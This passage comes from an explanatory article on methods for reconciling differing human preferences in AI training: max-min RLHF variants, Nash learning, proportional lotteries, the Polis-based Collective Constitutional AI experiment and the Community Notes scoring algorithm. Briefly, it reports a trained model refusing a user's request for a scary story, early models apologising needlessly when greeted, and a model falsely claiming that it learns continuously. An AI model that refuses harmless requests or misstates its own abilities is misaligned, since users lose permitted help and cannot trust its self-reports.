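| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

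The contrast with the bottom row is large but probably unfair, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe the data behind the max-min model as evenly split. The middle row is the closer comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF beats it for all six groups, by 1 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts and no human raters. With one comparison per prompt, the standard error of each win rate would be about 7 points.

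### Group robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the same worst-group idea without fitting reward models. They built on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons. The chatbot's loss for a group is low when training has raised the probability of the answers that the group chose relative to those it rejected. The objective is to make the highest group loss as low as possible:

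minimise over π: max over g of Loss(π, group g)

The algorithm gives each group a weight and increases that weight whenever the chatbot does badly on the group's comparisons. Groups with high accumulated losses then have more influence on the next update. The method's initials, GRPO, also stand for an unrelated and better-known training algorithm.

The larger difference from MaxMin-RLHF is that the developer must know each rater's group and add it to the prompt. The chatbot can then give different groups different answers to the same question. The method makes the chatbot serve the groups more equally, but it doesn't search for answers that several groups would support.

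*ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2025) also tells the model whose preferences to follow, using the names of communities on the discussion site Reddit. Naming the community during training substantially improved results, while substituting random names made them much worse. This approach avoids the need for compromise when a system knows who is asking and can answer people differently, but it can't help with a text that everyone sees, such as a public notice.

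Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Compared with a similar method that ignores the worst case, it improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in losses between countries. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the most popular one in that country, so the training data left out the preferences of minorities within each country.

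A group's loss can also be high because its members often contradict each other, rather than because the group is neglected. The loss then stays high whatever the chatbot does, and the algorithm keeps adding weight to that group.

### When the worst-off group is a small minority

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out in *SharedRep-RLHF* that this leaves small groups with poor reward models. The upper bound on a reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a group that supplies 1% has only 100, so its bound is about ten times as large as it would be with the full dataset. When they repeated the film-review experiment, the minority's scores came close to the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

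Their remedy assumes that groups share some values. The parameters of each group's reward model become a mixture of common features:

θ(u) = B × w(u)

B is a table of features learned from everyone's comparisons, and w(u) is a short list of weights for how much each feature matters to group u. The method then needs the minority's few comparisons only to estimate that group's weights. If groups have nothing in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

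Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. Both groups wanted short reviews, but the minority also wanted them to be positive. For the mathematics problems, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
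|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods fell well short. Sharing features helped most when the minority was smallest. In mathematics it did worse at 15% and 20%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared features only restricted its reward model. MaxMin-RLHF's mathematics score was also lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. The team designed both tasks around a shared preference, so the tests can't show how often real groups have one.

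### Objections to protecting the lowest group

A max-min rule can give one group a veto. It would reject a change that raised the scores of nine out of ten groups from 0.50 to 0.90 if the tenth group's score fell from 0.50 to 0.49. A group that dislikes every available answer has even more power, because its score is always the lowest and training responds only to its preferences, however slight.

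A group may have the lowest score only because of an arbitrary constant in its rewards, a problem that also affects DeepMind's reward model. A developer could remove the constant by measuring each group's improvement over the starting model, but this would ignore whether the starting model already served some groups worse than others.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose five groups are equally satisfied, and the standard error of the estimated score is 0.02 for four of them and 0.10 for the fifth, which has little data. With normally distributed errors, the fifth group will look worst off about 42% of the time, roughly twice the 20% expected if all five standard errors were equal. Max-min therefore tends to steer training towards the least reliable reward model, which is also the easiest to exploit. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated how much extra data is enough to identify the worst-off group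 correctly. The amount grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how distinguishable that group is from the next, so halving Δ multiplies it by 16.

A chatbot can also score well under MaxMin-RLHF without producing agreement. Suppose answer A scores 1 with the first group and 0 with the second, answer B does the reverse, and a compromise C scores 0.4 with both. A chatbot that alternates at random between A and B gives each group an average of 0.5, so, leaving aside the drift penalty, it scores higher than one that always answers C. A chatbot that sided with one group on taxes and the other on immigration could also score well. To reward agreement on each answer, a developer would have to take the lower of the two groups' scores for every answer before averaging. Alternating would then score 0, and always answering C would score 0.4.

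Chakraborty and colleagues defend max-min with the egalitarian rule that society should maximise the utility of its worst-off members, which they take from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice. The rule is most persuasive when a low score means serious harm, because maximising the mean would let many small gains outweigh that harm. In their experiments, helping the second group did little or no harm to the first. The extreme trade-offs in the objections may be rare in practice, though tests with simulated tastes can't show whether they are.

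Ramesh and colleagues concede that the max-min objective "might be overly conservative". They offer a version with a setting that trades worst-case against average performance, but leave open how to choose it. Even a small weight on the average can stop one group's small loss from blocking larger gains for the others. In the example with ten groups, the mean rises by 0.359 and the minimum falls by 0.01, so the change improves an objective that gives the minimum 97% of the weight and the mean 3%. The α setting in Bakker and colleagues' welfare function allows a similar range of compromises. Blending the minimum with the average doesn't fix the arbitrary constants, however, because the minimum still depends on comparing one group's rewards with another's.

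### Testing reward models against the axioms of voting

The Habermas Machine avoids comparing people's scores by simulating an election. A training method can likewise treat each rater's choices as votes. An answer that beats every other answer in head-to-head majority votes is called a Condorcet winner.

Ordinary RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner because it ranks answers by their Borda counts. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red even though three of the five like blue best. Without green, RLHF would favour blue.

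Theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies two of them to linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the first gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the head-to-head majorities form a consistent ranking, the rewards follow it.

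Even the best-fitting linear reward model can violate both, according to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026).

A linear rule based on Copeland's method, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win, satisfies both axioms. But *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes it as a combinatorial voting rule, so a developer can't get it just by training an ordinary reward model for longer.

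### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red beats blue by two votes to one, and by the same margin blue beats green and green beats red. No set of rewards can represent these results, because red would need a higher reward than blue, blue a higher reward than green, and green a higher reward than red.

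Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the reward and works with the comparisons themselves. It sets up a game between two chatbots, π and π′, and trains π to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π: min over π′ of P(an answer from π beats an answer from π′)

This is also a max-min objective, but the minimum is over rival chatbots, not groups of people. In the colour example, a chatbot that always says red loses two thirds of its contests against one that always says green. Only a chatbot that says each colour a third of the time wins half its contests against every rival.

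That solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that assigns probabilities to the options instead of choosing a single winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that NLHF produces a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random. A maximal lottery always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Adding near-copies of an answer can't change the outcome for the others, which avoids a problem with the Borda count.

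Tests of this theory on Gemma 2 2B used 2,048 simulated comparisons each. In the five-person example, ordinary RLHF chose red almost every time, while a method from the NLHF family chose blue. With circular preferences, RLHF arbitrarily settled on green, while the other method chose each colour about a third of the time. These tests confirm the theory for one-word answers but give little evidence about long answers, where the model has to predict preferences between texts that no one has compared.

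### A 51 to 49 split

If 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B, then A is the Condorcet winner and NLHF always gives it, because a model that sometimes answered B would lose to one that always answered A. RLHF without a drift penalty also always gives A. If the same 49% are in the minority on every question, they never get their preferred answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the result is unstable, because a small shift in opinion flips the chatbot completely from A to B.

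A drift penalty softens this. Under the RLHF formula from the earlier two-answer example, if the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 10, training raises A only to about 60%. But this protection depends on the strength of the penalty and how often the starting model gives each answer, not on what the minority wants.

Adding a compromise answer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose everyone ranks a third answer, C, second. A beats both rivals by 51 to 49, so NLHF still chooses A. The Borda count also puts A first, with an average win rate of 51% against 50% for C. Suppose also that people get a utility of 1 from their favourite answer, 0.7 from C and 0 from the other side's answer. C then has a minimum and a mean of 0.7, while A has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.51, so all three welfare rules from the first example would choose C. Head-to-head votes and the Borda count don't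 select C because they don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

### How much average satisfaction comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the worst damage that this missing information can do. They define an alignment method's distortion as

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained chatbot

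in the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model in which the gap between two answers' utilities is multiplied by a number s. A higher s means that users choose their better answer more reliably. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

which is about 2.5 when s is 5. NLHF achieves exactly this limit.

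The limit exists because comparisons barely distinguish a strong preference from a moderately strong one. Suppose s is 5 and a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from A and 0.1 from every other answer. When A is compared with another answer, the minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, so A wins about half its comparisons. Every other answer also wins about half, so the data don't distinguish A from the others, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

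RLHF and DPO have a higher worst case. Without a limit on drift, their distortion is at least about s for large s and grows no faster than s². With such a limit, it can grow exponentially. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. Training can only choose between two other answers, whose rewards mostly reflect how they did against the rare one. A tiny minority's strong preferences can then give the worse of the two a higher reward. NLHF avoids this by comparing the chatbot directly with every other version of it that the drift limit allows.

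That example relies on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model itself.

Low distortion also guarantees only a good average result across people. If both sides of the 51 to 49 split care equally, always giving the majority's answer achieves the best possible average.

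### Giving each opinion its share

Kim and colleagues aim for proportionality instead. They group people by their favourite answer and want the chatbot to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Picking a random person's favourite would do this perfectly, but pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each answer first, because different populations can produce identical comparisons.

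They do reveal an upper limit. Everyone who ranks an answer first also votes for it in every head-to-head contest, so its share of first choices can't exceed its worst result, m. The method gives each answer i a probability in proportion to that limit:

π(i) = m(i) / Σ m(j)

With only A and B, the chatbot gives A 51% of the time and B 49%. In the five-person colour example, it gives blue 60% of the time, red 40% and green never, again matching the first choices. The formula also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

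When C joins the 51 to 49 split, the limits are 0.51 for A and 0.49 each for B and C. The chatbot then gives A 34% of the time and B and C 33% each. Nobody ranks C first, and it gets a third of the probability only because the comparisons can't rule out that many people do.

Kim and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee both proportionality and the choice of a Condorcet winner, as the simple split shows. They add a setting that moves their method gradually from proportionality towards choosing the Condorcet winner. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional version's choice beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for NLHF. But the proportional version gave the worst-treated group's favourite 49% of its fair share of probability, whereas RLHF and NLHF gave some groups' favourites none.

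Results with a language model were weaker. When Qwen2.5-3B answered questions about favourite colours, the worst-treated group got 9% of its share, compared with almost zero under DPO. On ordinary instructions, where users wanted different levels of expertise, the group got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to errors by GPT-4.1, which they used to classify the answers.

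A proportional chatbot gives a large minority's preferred answer some of the time, but it chooses at random, so someone who prefers B may receive A. Neither answer needs any support from the other side. Showing several answers together would at least let people see both. Random choice also handles facts poorly, because if 10% of raters prefer a false answer to a true one, the chatbot gives the false answer 10% of the time.

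## Collective Constitutional AI: choosing training principles by agreement across opinion groups

Before training begins, a developer can apply the agreement test to the written principles that a chatbot will learn to follow. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, kept the rules that scored well across opinion groups, and trained a model on them.

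Collective Constitutional AI collected the votes with Polis, an open-source website that activists, journalists and governments have used since the 2010s. Its best-known use is in vTaiwan, a public consultation process that Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, helped develop.

### How Polis finds groups and scores statements

Each participant sees one short statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Participants can submit statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis*, the software then finds opinion groups in three steps:

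1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.
2. It turns each row into a point on a two-dimensional map, using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike land close together.
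3. It divides the map into groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle. The software tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

The groups come from votes and not from demographics, much as Community Notes infers viewpoints from past ratings. Polis then estimates how likely a member of group g is to agree with statement s, and multiplies the estimates:

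P(g, s) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

group-informed consensus(s) = P(1, s) × P(2, s) × … for every group

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score.

Suppose 98 people in group A and 48 in group B have voted on two statements:

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
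|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 94 agree: 95/100 = 0.95 | 9 agree: 10/50 = 0.20 | **71%** | 0.19 |
| T | 64 agree: 65/100 = 0.65 | 29 agree: 30/50 = 0.60 | 64% | **0.39** |

S ranks first in a plain vote, but T scores twice as high as S under group-informed consensus. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, designed the measure so that one small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously.

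### From 1,002 participants to 75 principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in full. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race. The team admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilots without this filter often submitted nonsense. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already interested in AI. Huang and colleagues did not expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but people can have heard of ChatGPT without having read about generative AI or discussed it.

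Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After CIP moderated the statements, 275 remained. Polis found two opinion groups, which had 708 and 386 members before the team removed invalid participants.

The team ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and took them from the top until it had 95 distinct ideas. Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles then used to train Claude, contained 95, and the team thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. The last statement included scored 0.723, above the median of 0.70, so more than half the statements were excluded.

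With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85% support in each, or 72% in one if the other is unanimous. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on legal theory, calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". The cut-off requires more than a majority, but the description is fair for a minority that Polis doesn't detect as a group. If 10% of each group opposes a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.81 and passes. Those opponents might share a religion or a disability and care a great deal about the issue, but if they otherwise vote like everyone else, Polis doesn't count their objection as a group's.

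The cut-off was also less precise than its three decimal places suggest. The surviving statements received at most about 140 votes each on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. For a statement with 85% support in both groups, those vote counts give the score a standard error of about 0.05, so some statements near the cut-off probably passed or failed by chance.

Three team members then merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions for comparing two answers. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final public constitution has 75 principles. About half its concepts overlap with Anthropic's constitution, but it puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

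### How principles became a training signal

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles. The developer has a model produce two responses to a prompt, then asks a grader model which response better fits a given principle. Many such choices form a preference dataset, which is then used for training as in RLHF. The experiment kept human judgements for helpfulness and used the grader's for harmlessness.

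Cross-group agreement therefore affects only the text of the principles. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and nothing in training checks whether both opinion groups would accept that answer. Both groups might want "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides" and still disagree about which account of a strike or a war is balanced. Which account gets rewarded then depends on the grader model and any leanings it has. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it, and suggest also asking participants to judge specific cases.

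Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (October 2023) acknowledges two problems with the training. The team used the same prompts to train on both constitutions, which it called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had little bearing on those prompts. Early versions of the models were also so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. The public had no part in that decision, although it greatly affected the models' behaviour.

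### How the public model compared with the standard one

The team trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard (Anthropic's own). They performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics:

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
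| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The 22-point Elo gap in harmlessness means that raters would prefer the standard model in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic earlier reported no significant difference.

The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The improvement on disability was among the largest, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic described the overall difference as "clear but small". There was only one training run per constitution, so it's hard to know how much of the difference would recur if the training were repeated.

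Choosing principles by agreement across groups did not make the model measurably more balanced politically. The team compared the models' answers to opinion-survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal, and both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. The public constitution made the model 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group, probably because the model declined to give opinions more often.

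The experiment compares principles chosen by the public with principles chosen by a company, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement rule. To isolate it, the team would have needed a third model, trained on the statements with the highest overall support. Participants agreed on so much that those statements might have been nearly the same as the ones the agreement rule selected.

The tests also don't measure whether the public model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Huang and colleagues instead give examples from prompts they wrote to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the standard model declined to take a view.

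Other examples show that harmless-sounding rules can lead to bad answers. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused a user's request for a scary story. Another principle favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it learned continuously and became smarter with more data. The standard model correctly answered that it did not learn from experience. The public constitution also requires truthfulness, but it has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles, and participants never saw how their rules would change an answer.

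### What the organisers decided

**Seed statements.** Organisers usually write some statements in advance so that the first participants have something to vote on. The team wrote 21 of these seeds after pilots without them had confused people, and based seven on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants added so many more statements. Yet ten of the seeds have clear counterparts in the final principles, nine of them almost word for word, and six of the ten were based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants might have proposed the same ideas unprompted, but the seeds account for part of the overlap between the final principles and Anthropic's constitution.

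The agreement rule also tends to leave out controversial statements. Of the eight seed statements the team had marked as potentially controversial, only the one on conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final list. Those on free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustice and support for democracy have none. The public constitution has the grader choose the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". Almost anyone can agree to these instructions, but they give the grader very little guidance.

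Huang and colleagues took the lack of polarisation as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. But Polis conversations produce a lot of agreement on most subjects. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 of them and found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis is also designed to show popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise equal statement that everyone rejected.

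**Moderation.** CIP removed about three quarters of the submitted statements, whereas organisers rejected about 45% across the conversations Gelauff studied. Many of the statements CIP removed were duplicates or nonsense, but other removals required judgement. For example, CIP excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that a constitution could not give a model that ability. Some participants may have seen this statement as a rule about how AI should behave, but nobody could vote for it after CIP removed it.

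Polis always reports between two and five groups. Its result also depends on the order of events, because each update starts from the previous grouping. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number in 42, usually a higher one. He does not claim that his numbers are more correct.

The choice of groups can change which statements pass. Suppose a statement has 90% support in group A and 85% in group B, so it scores 0.77. If B consists of two equal camps, one with 100% support and the other with 70%, the three-group score is 0.63. Adding groups also lowers every score. A statement with 85% support everywhere scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five. The team filled a quota of ideas, so lower scores overall would not have shortened its constitution, but a different grouping could have changed how the statements ranked. Huang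 and colleagues published the votes and their code, so other researchers can test this.

**Translation into principles.** Participants voted separately on whether the AI should say racist or sexist things, encourage racism, or discriminate by race or sexual preference. The team combined these statements into one principle, and participants did not vote on the merged principles. Merging stopped an idea from gaining extra weight just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better and that it is not sure it made the right choice.

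Rewording could also change the meaning. A statement that the AI should "never provide misinformation" became an instruction to choose the response "least intended to provide misinformation". The new wording is about apparent intent rather than accuracy, so a sincere but false answer would satisfy it.

Open Polis conversations are also vulnerable to duplicate voting, which paid recruitment largely avoids. Polis tracks participants by browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies can count as several people. A voting bloc large enough to form its own group could then block statements that everyone else supports.

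### Public input at AI companies since 2023

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to Claude's constitution. The company still chose the rest of the constitution itself.

OpenAI has since gathered public views on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a larger effort with just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States.

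Participants judged responses rather than voting on principles. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably differ, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

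This approach avoids one weakness of the 2023 experiment, because people judged actual answers, but it has no rule for agreement across groups. In an automated process, a model proposed changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In a second process, researchers read the responses and drafted changes themselves. OpenAI says it focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" and left disagreement among participants for future research. Average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with the Spec a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of the people nearly always disagree with it.

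OpenAI's internal review made the final decisions, adopting some changes for the next version of the Model Spec, deferring others and rejecting the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was least likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules. The company did not check the final wording with participants, and it reports no test of whether the changes altered a deployed model's answers. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

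Collective Constitutional AI could have used a stricter rule, the max-min rule, which scores each statement by its level of agreement in the group that agrees with it least. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process for drafting policies that ranks public responses this way across several demographic groups. The organisers choose the groups in advance, although the paper notes that they could instead use clusters of people who vote alike, as Polis does. In the earlier example, statement S would score 0.20 and T 0.60, so this rule also prefers T.

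## The Community Notes scoring algorithm

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, places every rater on a continuous scale of viewpoints, whereas Polis sorts people into groups before measuring agreement between them. Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta later built its own version on X's open-source code, and TikTok and Google run similar systems.

### How notes are written, rated and shown

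Volunteers called contributors write and rate the notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), they need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and no record of breaking X's rules. A contributor who finds a post misleading proposes a note, typically a sentence or two with links to sources. X now also accepts notes written by AI. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0.

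The post stays up throughout. X shows the note beneath it only if enough contributors from different points of view find the note helpful.

An early version of Birdwatch recommended any note that at least 84% of its raters found helpful. A large crowd from one side could meet that threshold alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter (2022) describe the replacement in the paper *Birdwatch*. The new algorithm adapts matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict a person's rating of a film from their past ratings and other people's.

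### The model and the display threshold

The algorithm predicts the rating that rater u gives note n:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- **μ** is a constant for the whole system, reflecting how readily people rate notes helpful.
- **i(u)** is the rater's intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- **f(u)** and **f(n)** are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when both have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ.
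- **i(n)** is the note intercept, which the algorithm uses as the note's helpfulness score.

Community Notes uses the product to discount support that a rater's viewpoint would predict, whereas a recommender system would use it to show people what they already like.

The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It finds all these numbers together, by making the following total as small as possible:

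Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ₁ × (squared intercepts) + λ₂ × (squared factors)

The last two terms are the regularisation, a penalty that discourages large values when there is little data. In the 2022 version, λ₁, which applies to intercepts, was 0.15, and λ₂, which applies to factors, was 0.03. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high intercept only if people across the range of viewpoints find it helpful.

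X shows a note if its intercept is at least about 0.40. In the 2022 version, a note at −0.08 or below received the label "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and notes in between received "Needs More Ratings".

That version also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with authors of poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half the ratings. They excluded careless raters, but also people who often disagreed with the provisional verdicts, whether or not they were right.

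X has since added other models and checks, including safeguards against coordinated rating. Outsiders can still reproduce the results because X publishes its code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and matched 99.7% of the statuses X had assigned.

### Three notes as fitted lines

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), a team from Stanford and X, point out in *Gaming Consensus* that once each rater's viewpoint and intercept are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point on a graph, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical axis. The note's viewpoint factor is the slope of the best-fitting line. The note intercept is the line's height at viewpoint 0, minus μ and the rater intercept.

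Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +0.5 and 20 have a viewpoint of −0.5. We ignore regularisation and assume μ plus the rater intercept is 0.17 for every rater.

| Note | Approval at +0.5 (80 raters) | Approval at −0.5 (20 raters) | Total approval | Slope | Height at 0 | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.60 | **0.43** |
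| 3 | 100% | 20% | **84%** | 0.8 | 0.60 | **0.43** |

Note 1 has 80% approval, but its line rises from 0 on one side to 1 on the other and crosses the middle at 0.50. Its intercept is 0.33, so it fails. Note 2 has only 60% approval, but its line is flat, and it passes with an intercept of 0.43.

The line runs through each camp's average rating, so its height in the middle is the plain average of the two approval rates, regardless of the camps' sizes. Unlike the minimum or the product, this average doesn't penalise uneven support. Note 3 therefore scores as highly as note 2, even though four fifths of one camp reject note 3.

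Note 3 fails a second check. X also requires a note's viewpoint factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). In this example, the factor equals the gap between the two camps' approval rates. A note therefore needs average approval of at least 57% and a gap of less than 50 percentage points.

Real raters are spread along the scale, and regularisation pulls intercepts towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings, so a note as close to the threshold as note 2 could fail in practice.

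The result also depends on where the scale's zero lies. The ratings don't determine this, because adding a constant c to every rater's viewpoint and subtracting c × f(n) from every note's intercept leaves all the predictions the same. Only the penalties fix the zero. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when those factors average zero, so it pulls the zero towards the larger camp. If the zero sat at the average viewpoint of these 100 raters, note 1 would score 0.63, which is its total approval minus 0.17. The algorithm reduces the majority's advantage, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the advantage disappears.

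### Why the algorithm uses one viewpoint dimension

Wojcik and colleagues gave each rater a single viewpoint number because they had little data. Half of all notes had four ratings or fewer, so a more flexible model could have fitted noise. A second number reduced the prediction error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, and it made the results harder to interpret and replicate. They expected to add more viewpoint numbers as more contributors joined.

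X still uses a single dimension. Selvam and colleagues say this works because that dimension captures the main disagreement, which is usually political. They argue that extra dimensions might capture differences in taste, such as writing style or humour. A note could then gain credit for appealing to both people who like jokes and people who don't.

The algorithm learns whichever division best explains the ratings, which may not be the one that matters most in a society. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes an example it heard from an expert. Contributors in a country with a clear left-right divide might still rate notes according to whether the posts being noted support a particular football star. The algorithm would then reward agreement between that player's fans and critics.

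X now has far more data than in 2022. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model on 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and each note two viewpoint numbers. They interpret the first as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

To check that the second dimension was real, they tested the model's predictions on ratings excluded from its training, using a smaller, more recent dataset. The typical error was 0.377 without viewpoints, 0.309 with one dimension, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. They also estimated raters' positions from their ratings of notes on other topics, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine. The second dimension improved those predictions more than the first did. It therefore reflects a stable trait of raters, though this test couldn't confirm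 that the trait is trust in institutions.

### Disputes that do not follow the main divide

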